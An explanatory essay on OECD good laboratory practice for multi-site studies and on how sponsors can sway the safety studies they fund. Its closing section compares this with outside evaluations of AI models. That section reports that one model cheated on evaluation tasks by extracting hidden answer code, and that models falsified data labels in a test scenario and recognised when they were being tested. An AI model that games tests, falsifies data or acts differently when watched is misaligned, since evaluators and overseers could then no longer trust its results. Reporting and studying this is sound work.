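Under the OECD's arrangement, the study director answers to the regulator for the whole trial, including whether its phases fit together. If each investigator answered only for his or her own phase, the regulator would have to deal with nine people in the wheat trial, and none of them would be responsible for the whole. The arrangement might still seem unfair to the director, who may have to answer for things he or she cannot know. If a field worker invents a spraying record and the investigator does not notice, the director probably won't either. The director's signature is therefore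 only as reliable as the investigators and QA staff behind it. The OECD acknowledges that the director "will have to rely heavily" on them and asks for their responsibilities in writing.

### QA staff at each site

The test facility's management designates one QA unit, usually its own, as the lead QA for the whole study. The lead QA makes sure somebody verifies the study plan and inspects the final report, and prepares a statement that includes or refers to the statements from all the test sites.

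QA staff at a test site inspect the work there under their own procedures, unless the lead QA requires otherwise. They send written results to the principal investigator, the test site's management, the study director, the test facility's management and the lead QA. One inspection at each of the nine test sites in the wheat trial would produce nine reports, each sent to five recipients, for a total of 45 deliveries. In a study at one site, QA staff report only to management and the study director. The extra deliveries are tedious, but they prevent a field station's manager from hiding a bad inspection from the people in charge of the study.

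OECD's newer *Quality Assurance and GLP* (2022) reduces the paperwork somewhat. When QA staff at a test site inspect the whole site or a routine process rather than this study, they don't have to send the report to the study director unless the findings could affect the phase done there. The director and the lead QA may still ask about these inspections.

The lead QA and the site's QA staff may also share the work. They then have to agree on who will check the relevant parts of the study plan, inspect the experimental work, check the raw data and the phase report, and, if there is no phase report, check the text on the phase in the final report. A small field station may have no QA staff. If the lead QA inspected all eight fields itself, the wheat trial would have two QA statements, one from the lead QA and one from the analytical laboratory.

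The regulator sees all ten statements if each stays in its investigator's phase report, which the study director attaches to the final report. Alternatively, the sites can send their statements to the lead QA, which reports their inspections in a single general statement. The single statement is easier to read, but a regulator that wants to know who inspected the fifth field may have to ask for that site's original statement.

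### Schedules, samples and procedures

A study that has a principal investigator should appear on the master schedule of every participating site. Each entry gives the study's unique identification, the names of the study director and the investigator, and the dates of the phase the site is responsible for. Sites that use their own numbering add a cross-reference.

These entries could help an inspector who suspects that a schedule is incomplete. If the seventh field station leaves the wheat trial off its master schedule, the inspector can find the omission by comparing that schedule with the study plan and the test facility's own schedule. When a laboratory runs a study alone, the study should appear on only one schedule, so if the laboratory leaves it off, the inspector has no other schedule to compare.

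The sponsor sends the weedkiller to the field sites, which send frozen wheat to the laboratory. For each shipment, the OECD wants procedures that state who does what and chain-of-custody records that document who had the material at each stage. The study director coordinates the timing and makes sure that the investigators understand these procedures. If one lorry carries material from several studies, staff have to keep each study's material separate and labelled. Field stations should not store the weedkiller in the same containers as harvested wheat, since traces on a bag could exceed the tiny amounts that the laboratory is looking for.

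Each station keeps a log accounting for all the weedkiller it receives, uses, returns or destroys. Investigators may not dispose of samples without the study director's written permission. At the end of the trial, they send their records to the director or put them in a suitable archive and report where they are. The records of the wheat trial could end up in ten archives, so the final report has to list the locations.

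Staff at a test site normally follow the site's own standard operating procedures. This is sensible because a worker who calibrates the same sprayer every week is more likely to make a mistake with unfamiliar instructions. If the study director wants all eight stations to collect samples in the same way, the study plan must specify the test facility's procedure, and each station's management must accept it in writing. If the facility revises the procedure during the trial, it sends every station the new version and makes sure they stop using the old one.

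### Compliance statements for each phase

When a phase ends, the principal investigator states in writing how far the work complied with GLP and provides evidence that QA staff inspected it. The investigator can either write a signed report on the phase, with enough commentary for the study director to interpret the results, or send the director the raw data to present in the final report.

The study director's compliance claim covers every phase and should be consistent with the investigators' declarations. If the investigator at the fourth field reports that a freezer had no temperature record, the director cannot claim full compliance for the trial. The final report must also identify any site that did not comply.

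If the analytical laboratory finds a calculation error after the report has been issued, the study director agrees on a correction with the investigator there, documents the correction and issues an amendment to the report.

### Four problems in the wheat trial

Suppose the study plan calls for 1 kilogram of weedkiller per hectare, or 10 grams on a plot of 100 square metres. At the third field, a badly calibrated sprayer applies 13 grams.

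This is a deviation, so the investigator corrects what they can and informs the study director as soon as practicable. The investigator may have the sprayer recalibrated immediately, but may not spray a second plot without approval, because that would be an amendment to the plan. The wheat will soon be past the right growth stage for spraying, and if the director does not answer in time, this field may have no valid result until the next year. The OECD therefore wants the director and the sites to agree in advance on how to approve amendments quickly.

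The overdosed plot may give too high a figure, because a higher dose probably leaves more residue. The director can report the result together with the deviation, and GLP leaves the regulator to decide whether it is usable. If the station tried to hide the mistake, its log of the weedkiller should show 3 grams more used than the plan required, although a dishonest station could falsify the log too.

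A courier is taking frozen grain from the fifth field to the analytical laboratory when the van breaks down, and the grain thaws before it arrives.

The field's investigator was responsible for packing and sending the samples properly, and the laboratory's investigator is responsible for analysing them. Neither controlled the van. The study director has to coordinate the movement of samples between sites, and so is responsible for them between the two phases. The courier works for none of these people. A contract may make the courier pay for the loss, but the courier does not answer to the regulator for the data.

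The laboratory should record the condition of the grain, inform the director and keep the samples. The director must then find out whether the weedkiller breaks down in thawed grain. If it does, the laboratory will measure too little of it, which is more dangerous than measuring too much because it makes the food look safer than it is. A temperature recorder in the box would show how long the grain was warm, but the OECD says only that such monitoring "may be appropriate", so a trial can follow its guidance without one. If the field station kept spare frozen samples, the director can ask for those.

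The investigator at the sixth field resigns after the spraying but before the harvest. The station's management appoints a replacement, after consulting the sponsor, the study director and the test facility's management if necessary. It promptly informs the study director so that he or she can amend the study plan. The new name must also go on the station's master schedule.

The replacement then has to assess whether the work up to that point complied with GLP, but did not see the spraying and can judge it only from the records. A badly kept notebook is therefore a much bigger problem after a resignation than before. Until someone takes over, the study director has no representative at the field site and should probably supervise the work there directly. The OECD does not set a deadline for appointing a replacement.

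The sponsor wants data from a hot, dry region, and the best location for the eighth field is in a country without a GLP monitoring authority.

The OECD does not forbid using a field station that no monitoring authority has checked. The test facility's management has to document why it chose the site and warn the site's management that inspectors may come from the country that receives the study. The other requirements still apply. An investigator can run the field work properly under GLP, and the lead QA can inspect it, but without a check by a monitoring authority, the regulator has only the assurances of people who work on the study.

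If the eighth field did not follow GLP, the study director says so in the final report and can still claim compliance for the other sites. The regulator may then disregard the eighth field. It can probably do so even if the field did comply, because the field is in a country outside the MAD system. GLP does not set the number of fields a residue trial needs, so the sponsor should ask the regulator beforehand whether seven would be enough.

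### When the sponsor's own laboratory is a test site

Manufacturers often have good analytical laboratories and, because they developed the chemical, may already have a method for detecting it. A sponsor may therefore want the frozen wheat sent back to its own laboratory, which Document No. 13 allows. The sponsor's staff and operations then come under the study director's control for that work. The director and the CRO's management may visit the laboratory, and the lead QA may inspect it. The director must state in the final report how far the sponsor's work complied with GLP.

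Although the sponsor pays the CRO that employs the study director, the director decides whether the sponsor's chemists may depart from the study plan. The sponsor also has an interest in the result, because a low residue makes the weedkiller easier to register.

Rajashekhar warns sponsors not to interfere in communication between the study director and the principal investigators, and says investigators should send their results to the director, not only to the sponsor. Both problems could arise in the wheat trial, where one investigator works in the sponsor's laboratory and has a manager who wants to see the figures as soon as they are ready. If the manager sees them first and asks for a repeat analysis of the two highest, the director may not hear of it for weeks. The investigator should record every analysis, including those later repeated, and tell the director about any departure from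 the plan.

The OECD also states that commercial and confidentiality agreements should not prevent the exchange of information the study needs, but it gives the director few ways to enforce this. A director who cannot get the records can refuse to claim GLP compliance for the sponsor's phase, and the regulator may then reject the data. A director may hesitate to do this to a large customer.

### American rules and the 2016 proposal

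The American GLP regulations still do not define a principal investigator or a test site, although an American official chaired the Vail workshop and an OECD draft of December 2001 lists the United States among the fourteen countries that commented on what became Document No. 13. The European Commission (1999) issued a directive that made the revised Principles, including the section on the principal investigator, part of EU law.

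The wheat trial would go to the EPA, since the FDA does not regulate this kind of field work. The FDA's rules apply to medicines, where one laboratory may run the study and another analyze the blood samples. According to Swidersky, the FDA expects every site in a study to comply with GLP unless the protocol notes otherwise. It also expects the protocol to name the sites and investigators, although the regulations do not require this. Nor do the regulations require QA staff to report to a principal investigator. An American sponsor can use contracts to set up much the same arrangement as in Europe, but the investigator's duties then come from the contract, not the law.

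According to Swidersky, the OECD allows a temporary replacement when a study director is ill or on a long holiday, while the FDA does not. A company that plans to submit a study under both systems would have to follow the stricter rule.

In December 2010, the FDA published an advance notice, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2010), asking whether it should amend its regulations. One concern was that when inspectors found problems in a study, the agency often had difficulty determining whether the QA unit had failed to inspect the study adequately (FDA, 2010). According to Swidersky, the FDA can see a laboratory's internal QA reports only if the laboratory offers them or a court orders it to hand them over. Judging QA inspections is harder in a multi-site study, where several QA units may each have inspected a part.

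About 90 commenters replied (FDA 2017). The working group on the new rule included the EPA, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Agriculture and the FDA's own centres.

In August 2016 the agency published a proposed rule, FDA (2016), under the same title as the notice. The rule would have required every laboratory to have a "GLP Quality System" and given management more duties, including more for maintaining standard operating procedures. According to the FDA's summary, it would also have changed the definition of a testing facility to cover studies at one site or several, and adjusted people's roles to match. Brennan (2016), in *FDA Proposes New Rule to Overhaul Regulations for Nonclinical Studies*, put its length at 142 pages. The proposal would have amended the FDA's regulations and not the EPA's, so it would not have changed the rules for a residue trial.

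The industry agreed that the old regulations needed revising but had reservations about the proposed new ones. The FDA extended the comment period in October 2016 (FDA, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Extension of Comment Period*, 2016). In comments submitted the following January, BIO, an American biotechnology industry association, recalled that it had applauded the plan to revise the regulations when the FDA first raised it (BIO, 2017). *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations* (Brennan, 2017) reported that month that Pfizer, Novartis, Celgene, Bristol-Myers Squibb and more than 170 others had criticised the proposal or asked for clarification.

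The FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. In November 2023 it asked the White House budget office to extend its approval of the paperwork that the existing regulations require, according to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Requirements for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023). It started the same routine process again in April 2026, with comments due by 29 June, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026). An American laboratory that analyses blood samples for somebody else's study therefore still works under regulations that do not define its role.

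## How a sponsor can influence a study it pays for

A sponsor usually knows its substance better than the laboratory does, and the OECD expects it to check the laboratory's work, so the two have good reasons to talk throughout a study. But the sponsor also hopes for a particular result, and the laboratory hopes for another contract. The OECD's *Position Paper Regarding Possible Influence of Sponsors on Conclusions of GLP Studies* (2020), No. 21 in the GLP series, was drafted by a group from ten countries and describes situations in which these interests could distort a study.

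The group started from a "perception" that sponsors may influence studies, and concluded that the GLP Principles and earlier guidance did not cover the issue sufficiently. It did not describe actual cases or estimate how common the problem is.

Document No. 21 makes the test facility's management responsible for keeping studies free from outside influence. It also strongly recommends that the study director and the sponsor's representative be different people. Most of its other safeguards are about records. The laboratory keeps its correspondence with the sponsor so that an inspector can find out who asked for what.

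### Comments on the draft report

Suppose the rats in the ninety-day weedkiller study receive 10, 50 or 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day. In the draft report, the study director describes enlarged livers at the two higher doses as harmful. The regulator will look for the highest dose that caused no harm, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). In this draft, it is 10 milligrams.

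The sponsor's toxicologist reads the draft and comments that the livers of the animals given 50 milligrams had only adapted to breaking down a foreign chemical. If the study director agrees, the NOAEL rises to 50. A regulator that divides the NOAEL by 100, a common safety margin for people, would then accept five times as much exposure.

The toxicologist may be right, since some liver enlargement is harmless and the sponsor may have seen the same effect in earlier studies. The OECD therefore allows sponsors to comment. It recommends that the laboratory keep the relevant correspondence, the draft versions or both, and strongly recommends that QA staff audit the report after the study director has dealt with the comments.

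That audit would catch a liver weight that no longer matched the raw data. It probably wouldn't settle whether the enlargement was harmful, because only the interpretation of the weights changed between the two versions. An inspector could find the change by reading the correspondence or the first draft, but the regulator receives only the final report and may have no reason to ask for either.

A sponsor can also delay a study by not commenting on the draft report. The study then stays open, and its records are more at risk because they have not been archived. The OECD advises laboratories to set a deadline for comments in the study plan or contract, after which the study director issues the report with or without them. The laboratory has to negotiate this deadline while it is still trying to win the sponsor's business.

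Sponsors sometimes ask for interim results. A laboratory may provide them as long as the study director does not claim GLP compliance for them. A regulator may refuse an interim report that it did not request, because the GLP Principles recognise only the final report. Regulators sometimes request one, for example in a public health emergency.

### Test sites, staff and quality assurance

In a multi-site study, the sponsor may choose the laboratory that analyses the blood samples. That laboratory may then regard the sponsor as its real customer and take its questions to the sponsor instead of the study director.

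The OECD says that direct communication about a study phase between a test site and the sponsor, without the study director, "must be avoided", which is firmer than its wording on draft reports. This applies even when the site is the sponsor's own laboratory, as often happens with blood analysis in medicine studies. The rule is hard to enforce because a telephone call leaves no record unless one of the callers makes one.

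Some sponsors want to carry out a phase of a study in one of their own laboratories that does not follow GLP, saying the work is too difficult for a GLP facility. The OECD notes that they may ask for this even when a suitable GLP facility exists. Some monitoring authorities require notice of the arrangement and must approve it. The test facility keeps the correspondence about the choice, and the study director assesses how the site's non-compliance affects the study's validity.

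The sponsor's organisation can also employ the study director while contractors, perhaps in other countries, do all the experimental work. The test facility is then little more than the study director's office. The OECD still expects the facility to have systems that comply with GLP, to hold the phase reports or the raw data, and to be inspected by its national authority.

The sponsor's staff may also work on the study themselves, for instance when a substance has to be given through a specific surgical procedure that they know how to perform. Someone whose employer hopes for a clean result is then handling the animals. For the duration of the study, these people come under the test facility's control:

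- The facility's management approves their competence and keeps records of their training in GLP and in its own procedures.
- They report any deviation directly to the study director.
- The study plan states that the sponsor supplied them, and the final report describes what they did.

The OECD is most wary of a sponsor that provides the study's QA, or hires a contractor to do it, because QA is meant to be an independent check. If there is no alternative, for example because a critical phase needs a specialist inspector, the study plan has to justify the arrangement. The facility's management formally appoints the outside inspector, who reports to management and the study director as usual.

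The OECD encourages sponsors to audit the laboratories they use, but the audit must stay separate from the laboratory's own systems and must not influence the outcome of the study. If the sponsor's auditor notices that a technician skipped a weighing, the laboratory records the deviation itself.

### Stopping a study or taking it out of GLP

A sponsor can stop paying for a study at any time, perhaps because it has dropped the product for commercial reasons or because it has learned that the rats are developing tumours. In either case, Document No. 21 says the laboratory should amend the study plan and the master schedule and keep the messages in which the sponsor justified the decision.

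The OECD asks for the same records when a sponsor wants to change a GLP study into a non-GLP study. The work may continue, but the sponsor can no longer present the result as GLP data. The master schedule should show the change.

An inspector who visits the laboratory can therefore see that something happened. The regulator assessing the weedkiller probably can't, because it does not normally receive the laboratory's master schedule. The sponsor could order a new study from another laboratory, whose records would not include the first.

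### Reopening a finished report

A sponsor that dislikes a final report may ask the laboratory to add data or reanalyse the existing data. If laboratories agreed to this freely, a sponsor could try one statistical test after another until a liver effect was no longer significant.

Document No. 21 allows new data or a new analysis in a finished report only in exceptional circumstances, such as a request from a receiving authority to reassess the statistics. Monitoring authorities usually refuse when the request comes from the sponsor or the laboratory, although most decide case by case. If a study is reopened, all the original data stay in the report, and any extra work needs an amendment to the study plan.

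Some sponsors ask the laboratory to collect extra samples for their own research. The study plan must schedule this sampling, and the study director must state in the final report that it was outside the GLP study and did not interfere with it. Some monitoring authorities may also require the laboratory to report the results of this research. Otherwise a sponsor could learn something unfavourable about its substance from the study's animals and leave it out of the report.

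### One multi-site study or several separate studies

The wheat trial had ten sites but was a single study with one study director. A sponsor can also divide work into formally independent studies. In the OECD's example, one study covers dosing the animals, a second covers analyzing their blood plasma, and a third covers calculating how the body absorbs and removes the substance.

| | One multi-site study | Three separate studies |
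|---|---|---|
| Study plans | 1 | 3 |
| Study directors | 1 | 3 |
| Final reports | 1 | 3 |
| Who puts the results together | The study director | The sponsor |

Suppose the first laboratory sees no ill effects in the rats, and the second finds almost no weedkiller in their blood. The most important conclusion is that the rats may have stayed healthy because they absorbed so little. In a multi-site study, the study director would have both results and be responsible for interpreting them together. With separate studies, each director could write an accurate report on one part, and only the sponsor would be responsible for the two reports as a whole.

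The OECD permits the arrangement if each study complies with GLP and its plan and report clearly refer to the related studies. Each study director must define the test item and the test system (the animals, cells or apparatus under study) and give a conclusion. The laboratories must document every transfer of material. The OECD concedes that the test item can be difficult to define and characterise in a study that consists only of analysis or calculation.

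The OECD warns that some receiving authorities may refuse a safety study split up in this way. It does not name these authorities or give their reasons, but a regulator could reasonably object that no single person independent of the sponsor is responsible for the whole study. A sponsor may have legitimate practical reasons for splitting the work, such as using specialist laboratories that already run these analyses as separate studies. It should ask the regulator whether the arrangement is acceptable before any animals are dosed.

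### A second opinion on tissue slides

At the end of many toxicity studies, a pathologist examines thin slices of the animals' organs under a microscope. The pathologist has to judge whether a few odd cells are damage or normal variation, so a second pathologist often reviews some of the slides. GLP does not require this peer review, but most receiving authorities expect some, according to the OECD's *Guidance on the GLP Requirements for Peer Review of Histopathology* (2014), No. 16 in the series.

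The sponsor may choose who reviews the pathology findings, or have its own staff do the review. Suppose the laboratory's pathologist finds liver damage in four of ten rats at the middle dose, and the reviewer thinks three of the four are normal. If the laboratory's pathologist accepts this, the study may end with a higher NOAEL. A reviewer who has examined the same substance in five earlier studies may well be the best person to notice a mistaken diagnosis, and can keep the terminology consistent across studies, but that reviewer's salary may also depend on the product.

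The OECD asks that the study plan describe how the review will work and that the laboratory record which tissues the reviewer saw and when. The laboratory should also keep all correspondence about the slides between itself, the sponsor and the reviewer, including minutes of teleconferences. If the two pathologists disagree, they should follow a written, unbiased procedure, and an independent expert or panel can settle the matter. The final report should give the reviewer's name and affiliation, so that a regulator can see whether the reviewer works for the sponsor. The reviewer's notes on individual slides do not normally have to be kept.

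How much the regulator learns also depends on when the review takes place. In a retrospective review, the laboratory's pathologist has already signed the pathology report, and any change to it needs an amendment that the regulator can read. In a contemporaneous review, the two pathologists confer before the laboratory's pathologist signs the report. FDA's non-binding guidance *Pathology Peer Review in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2021) treats this as part of normal diagnosis, so the pathology report need not mention any resulting changes. Under the OECD's list of questions, the final report similarly has to discuss significant differences only after a retrospective review. After a contemporaneous one, the laboratory keeps the correspondence about differences that could affect the study's conclusions.

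A sponsor's reviewer who persuades the laboratory's pathologist before the report is signed can change the outcome without the regulator reading about it. The FDA's draft guidance was stricter. In a sentence quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, it called for the reviewer to document a difference of interpretation before discussing it with the laboratory's pathologist. The final version does not contain that sentence.

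The FDA asks the laboratory's pathologist to write down diagnoses and interpretations before a contemporaneous review begins. It also wants the study file to contain records of communications about relevant differences of opinion. As one option, it suggests locking the first diagnoses in an electronic system before the reviewer starts. An inspector could then compare the first diagnoses with the later ones slide by slide. This is probably the strongest check available, but the FDA leaves the choice to the laboratory and the sponsor.

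Both authorities allow the review to take place outside a GLP facility if the study plan and final report disclose this. The OECD allows it because the leading expert on a particular tissue may not work in a GLP facility. The RQA published a question to the UK's medicines regulator that described a "trend for sponsors to leave GLP compliance monitoring programmes for their pathology activities". If that is right, more sponsor pathologists now review slides in places that GLP inspectors do not routinely visit.

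### Studies that never reach the regulator

A sponsor does not need to influence the laboratory if it can leave an unfavourable study out of its application. The OECD's documents do not forbid this, but the European Union (EU) has tried to prevent it for products that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses, such as pesticides and food additives. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) followed public concern, including a citizens' initiative to ban glyphosate, that EFSA relied mainly on industry's own studies.

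Under Article 32b, which the Regulation added to EU food law, a company that commissions a study to support an application must notify EFSA without delay of the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. A laboratory in the EU must separately notify EFSA and name the company that commissioned the study. EFSA keeps the notifications in a database, and the authorities compare them with the application when it arrives.

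Suppose a company orders three rat studies from laboratories in the EU, the second finds tumours, and the company submits only the other two. The database should contain the second study, because the laboratory had to report it when the company ordered it, before anyone knew the result. The application is then invalid unless the company has a valid justification for leaving the study out. The company may resubmit with the missing study, but the authorities wait six months after receiving that study before assessing whether the application is valid.

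An application is invalid if it contains a study that the company or the laboratory failed to notify without a valid justification. The company can notify the study late and resubmit, but must again wait six months. If EFSA discovers during its risk assessment that an application lacks some of the data from a notified study, EFSA's deadline stops running until six months after the company has supplied all the data.

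A company that leaves out a study does not get an assessment until it submits the study or justifies the omission. The six-month delay alone might not deter a company from hiding a bad study.

For pesticides, a member state applies these rules during application intake. According to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023), EFSA shares information with the member state on a "need-to-know basis" so that the member state can check the notifications, and EFSA can ask the applicant for justifications during the later risk assessment.

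The system has several gaps:

- Laboratories outside the EU have to notify only if an agreement with their country provides for it. For a study in any other country, EFSA depends on the company's own notification.
- Article 32b does not define a valid justification. EFSA has to make arrangements for requesting justifications and publishing them, so outsiders can at least judge them afterwards.
- The duty covers studies "to support an application". A company might describe an early study as internal research, and only its documents could show otherwise.
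- EFSA publishes the notifications only after it has received a corresponding application. If the company abandons the product, the public does not learn of the studies.
- If the company and the laboratory both stay silent and the company leaves the study out, EFSA has nothing to compare.

An inspector could find an unreported study by comparing the laboratory's master schedule with EFSA's database. The Regulation required European Commission experts to visit laboratories by 28 March 2025 to check whether they complied with testing standards and the duty to notify. The Commission then had to present the findings in an overview report and propose legislation if necessary. A separate evaluation of EFSA's performance was due by 28 March 2026. The visits test the rule more directly, but they can reveal unreported studies only at the laboratories the experts choose.

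The European Union also requires a company that wants to renew an approval to tell EFSA which studies it plans and how it will carry them out. EFSA consults the public and then advises on the design. In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission studies, which the EU pays for.

### Whether funding changes results in animal studies

Reviews of clinical trials, which test medicines in people, have repeatedly found that industry-funded trials report results more favourable to the sponsor. There is less research on animal studies, and the best-known comparison had an unexpected result.

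In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) examined 63 published animal studies of whether statins, the cholesterol-lowering medicines, reduced the fatty deposits that narrow arteries. They could combine the results of 49 of these studies. They expected industry-sponsored studies to report larger benefits, but the studies without industry sponsorship did.

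The analysis expressed each benefit as a standardised mean difference, the gap between treated and untreated animals divided by the spread of the measurements. A more negative number means less disease in the treated animals. The 15 studies with some industry funding averaged -0.73 (95 per cent confidence interval -1.00 to -0.47), and the 23 with only other funding averaged -1.99 (-2.68 to -1.31). Statins therefore looked more than twice as effective in studies that companies had not paid for. The other 11 studies did not disclose their funding.

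The written conclusions, however, favoured the statin more often in studies with some industry funding (18 of 19) than in studies without it (21 of 28). That difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups just includes the value for no difference.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company gains from modest results in animals, which save it from paying for clinical trials of medicines that will fail, and from generous results in people, which help it win approval. The data cannot test this guess about motives. Only three of the 63 studies had industry funding alone, and 45 of the 47 with a known sponsor did not report whether the sponsor had taken part in the work. Alternatively, university researchers may find it easier to publish striking results, which would inflate their group's average.

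The methods were often weak, whoever paid. None of the studies reported hiding the allocation of animals to groups from the investigators or calculating in advance how many animals they needed. Only 22 reported blinding the investigators to which animals had received the drug.

The statin result is also weak evidence about GLP studies, because all 63 studies tested whether the drug worked and none tested for harm. A company testing for harm has a different incentive, since it hopes to find nothing. A follow-up, *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies*, added 45 studies of statins and bone, but industry had funded only six of them, too few for a firm comparison.

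There is less evidence on harm, and it is easier to dispute. The 2023 consensus statement *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* argues that sponsors can bias a study through how they frame the question, design the experiment, analyse the data and word the conclusions. It cites a 2019 EPA evaluation of research on the weedkiller paraquat and Parkinson's disease, in which the agency noted that industry-sponsored studies "mostly present null results". Bias in the industry studies could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency among other researchers to publish mainly positive findings.

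Atrazine, another weedkiller, shows why reviews cannot easily settle the question. Scientific American reported in *EPA Relies on Industry-Backed Studies to Assess Health Risks* that companies with a financial interest in atrazine had paid for thousands of the studies the EPA was using. Many of these had never been published or independently peer reviewed. The EPA's evidence also left out some independent studies that had found possible harm, though the agency defended the company-funded evidence as "scientifically more robust" than the independent work.

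Researchers have compared published animal studies of atrazine's effects on reproduction and development according to who paid for them. The comparison excludes unpublished studies, which are more likely to have followed GLP.

### What GLP records can show about bias

GLP records are good evidence of how a laboratory carried out and reported a study. If a sponsor asks the laboratory to cut a sentence from the report, the request should be in the correspondence. An auditor who suspects pressure on a study can therefore trace what happened, provided that the requests were in writing and the laboratory kept them.

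A sponsor can have a much larger effect before the study starts, by proposing the design. Suppose the middle dose of the weedkiller damages the liver of one rat in five. The chance that no rat shows damage is about 11 per cent in a group of ten (0.8 to the tenth power) and about 33 per cent in a group of five. Both studies could comply fully with GLP, but the smaller one would be about three times as likely to miss the damage at that dose.

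The OECD's Test Guidelines limit how a sponsor can design a study, and a regulator can object to the design in the study plan. But the plan shows only the design that the sponsor and study director chose, not which designs they rejected or whether the sponsor knew from earlier experiments outside GLP that one strain of rat was less sensitive than another.

Monitoring authorities could use the correspondence that laboratories now keep to answer part of the question about funding. They could compare the first drafts of a few hundred reports with the final versions and count how often a sponsor's comments raised the NOAEL and how often they lowered it. OECD Document No. 21 does not include such a count.

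## Developers that commission outside evaluators

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which run products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before a company releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it behaves as intended when it works unsupervised. The company also gives some outside evaluators early access, and usually summarises their findings in a system card, the report on tests and risks that accompanies the model.

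A developer that commissions an outside evaluation is in much the same position as a pesticide maker that orders a rat study. It owns the product, knows more about it than the tester does, and wants to sell it. GLP does not cover AI models, so contracts set most of the rules that the GLP Principles set for a toxicity study.

### The terms of an engagement

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how the company works with outsiders. Some evaluators run their own tests on an early version of a model. Others review OpenAI's methods, and panels of subject experts try the model on realistic tasks and answer a survey.

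All outside evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. By default, OpenAI gives them versions that it intends to release, and it allows deeper access when it considers this necessary for a safety question. For example, they may receive a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. An evaluator testing a model's knowledge of viruses learns little from a version that refuses the questions. Some evaluators can also read the chain of thought, the text that a model generates while working towards an answer. This text may show that the model recognised it was being tested, even if the final answer does not.

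OpenAI offers to pay every outside evaluator, in money or in credits for using its models, and promises that no payment depends on the results. Some evaluators decline, but OpenAI does not name them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do without human help, takes no payment. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

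The contracts matter most when the evaluator wants to publish. OpenAI published excerpts from several. Under one of them, the evaluator may publish research from its work only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, the contract's terms, and anything an unreleased model produced. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use that version on the planned publication date. An evaluator that tested a slightly earlier version than the one released might therefore need permission to quote the earlier version's answers even after the launch. The answers of a helpful-only model would probably stay confidential permanently.

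Another excerpt, which refers to a "Researcher", is less restrictive. Non-commercial research on the released version needs no approval, and most other information stops being confidential after two years. OpenAI's evaluators apparently do not all work under the same terms, and readers of their findings cannot easily tell which terms applied.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. METR chose the question and the method. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It used its own collection of software tasks.

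OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also sent a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR's report does not give the length of the testing period.

The measurement went wrong because the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had never detected so much cheating by a public model in its usual harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

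| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was open about using the sponsor's scores, but its conclusion is weaker evidence than a result of its own would have been.

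METR also explained the limits of its evaluation, which mostly measured abilities and did little to test alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a future model seemed to misbehave less, however, it might be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. According to METR, a traditional test before release cannot settle which, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, as an embedded evaluator might have.

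OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential information, and METR states that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

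That note is more candid than anything the OECD asks a laboratory to disclose about its sponsor. Its one weakness, which METR could not fix, is that if OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, the public would probably not have read a note about that either.

### Apollo Research and GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their users or developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's most capable model, summarises Apollo's work. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days.

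The evaluation used six test environments. In one, Astra worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models and falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra entered no false labels in 20,000 runs.

Apollo did not claim an improvement, although the results appear to show a large one. At the "max" reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. For this reason, and because it had so little time, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour "substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

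Apollo also lacked a proper comparison because it had never had access to Sol's chain of thought. Instead, it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. At the "xhigh" reasoning setting, the rates were 41.1 per cent for Astra and 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Three days is short even by the standards of the field. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, sorted its tests into tiers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute expected to need a few days for light, automated tests, which give low confidence, one or two weeks for tests that support meaningful conclusions, and several weeks for the most thorough ones.

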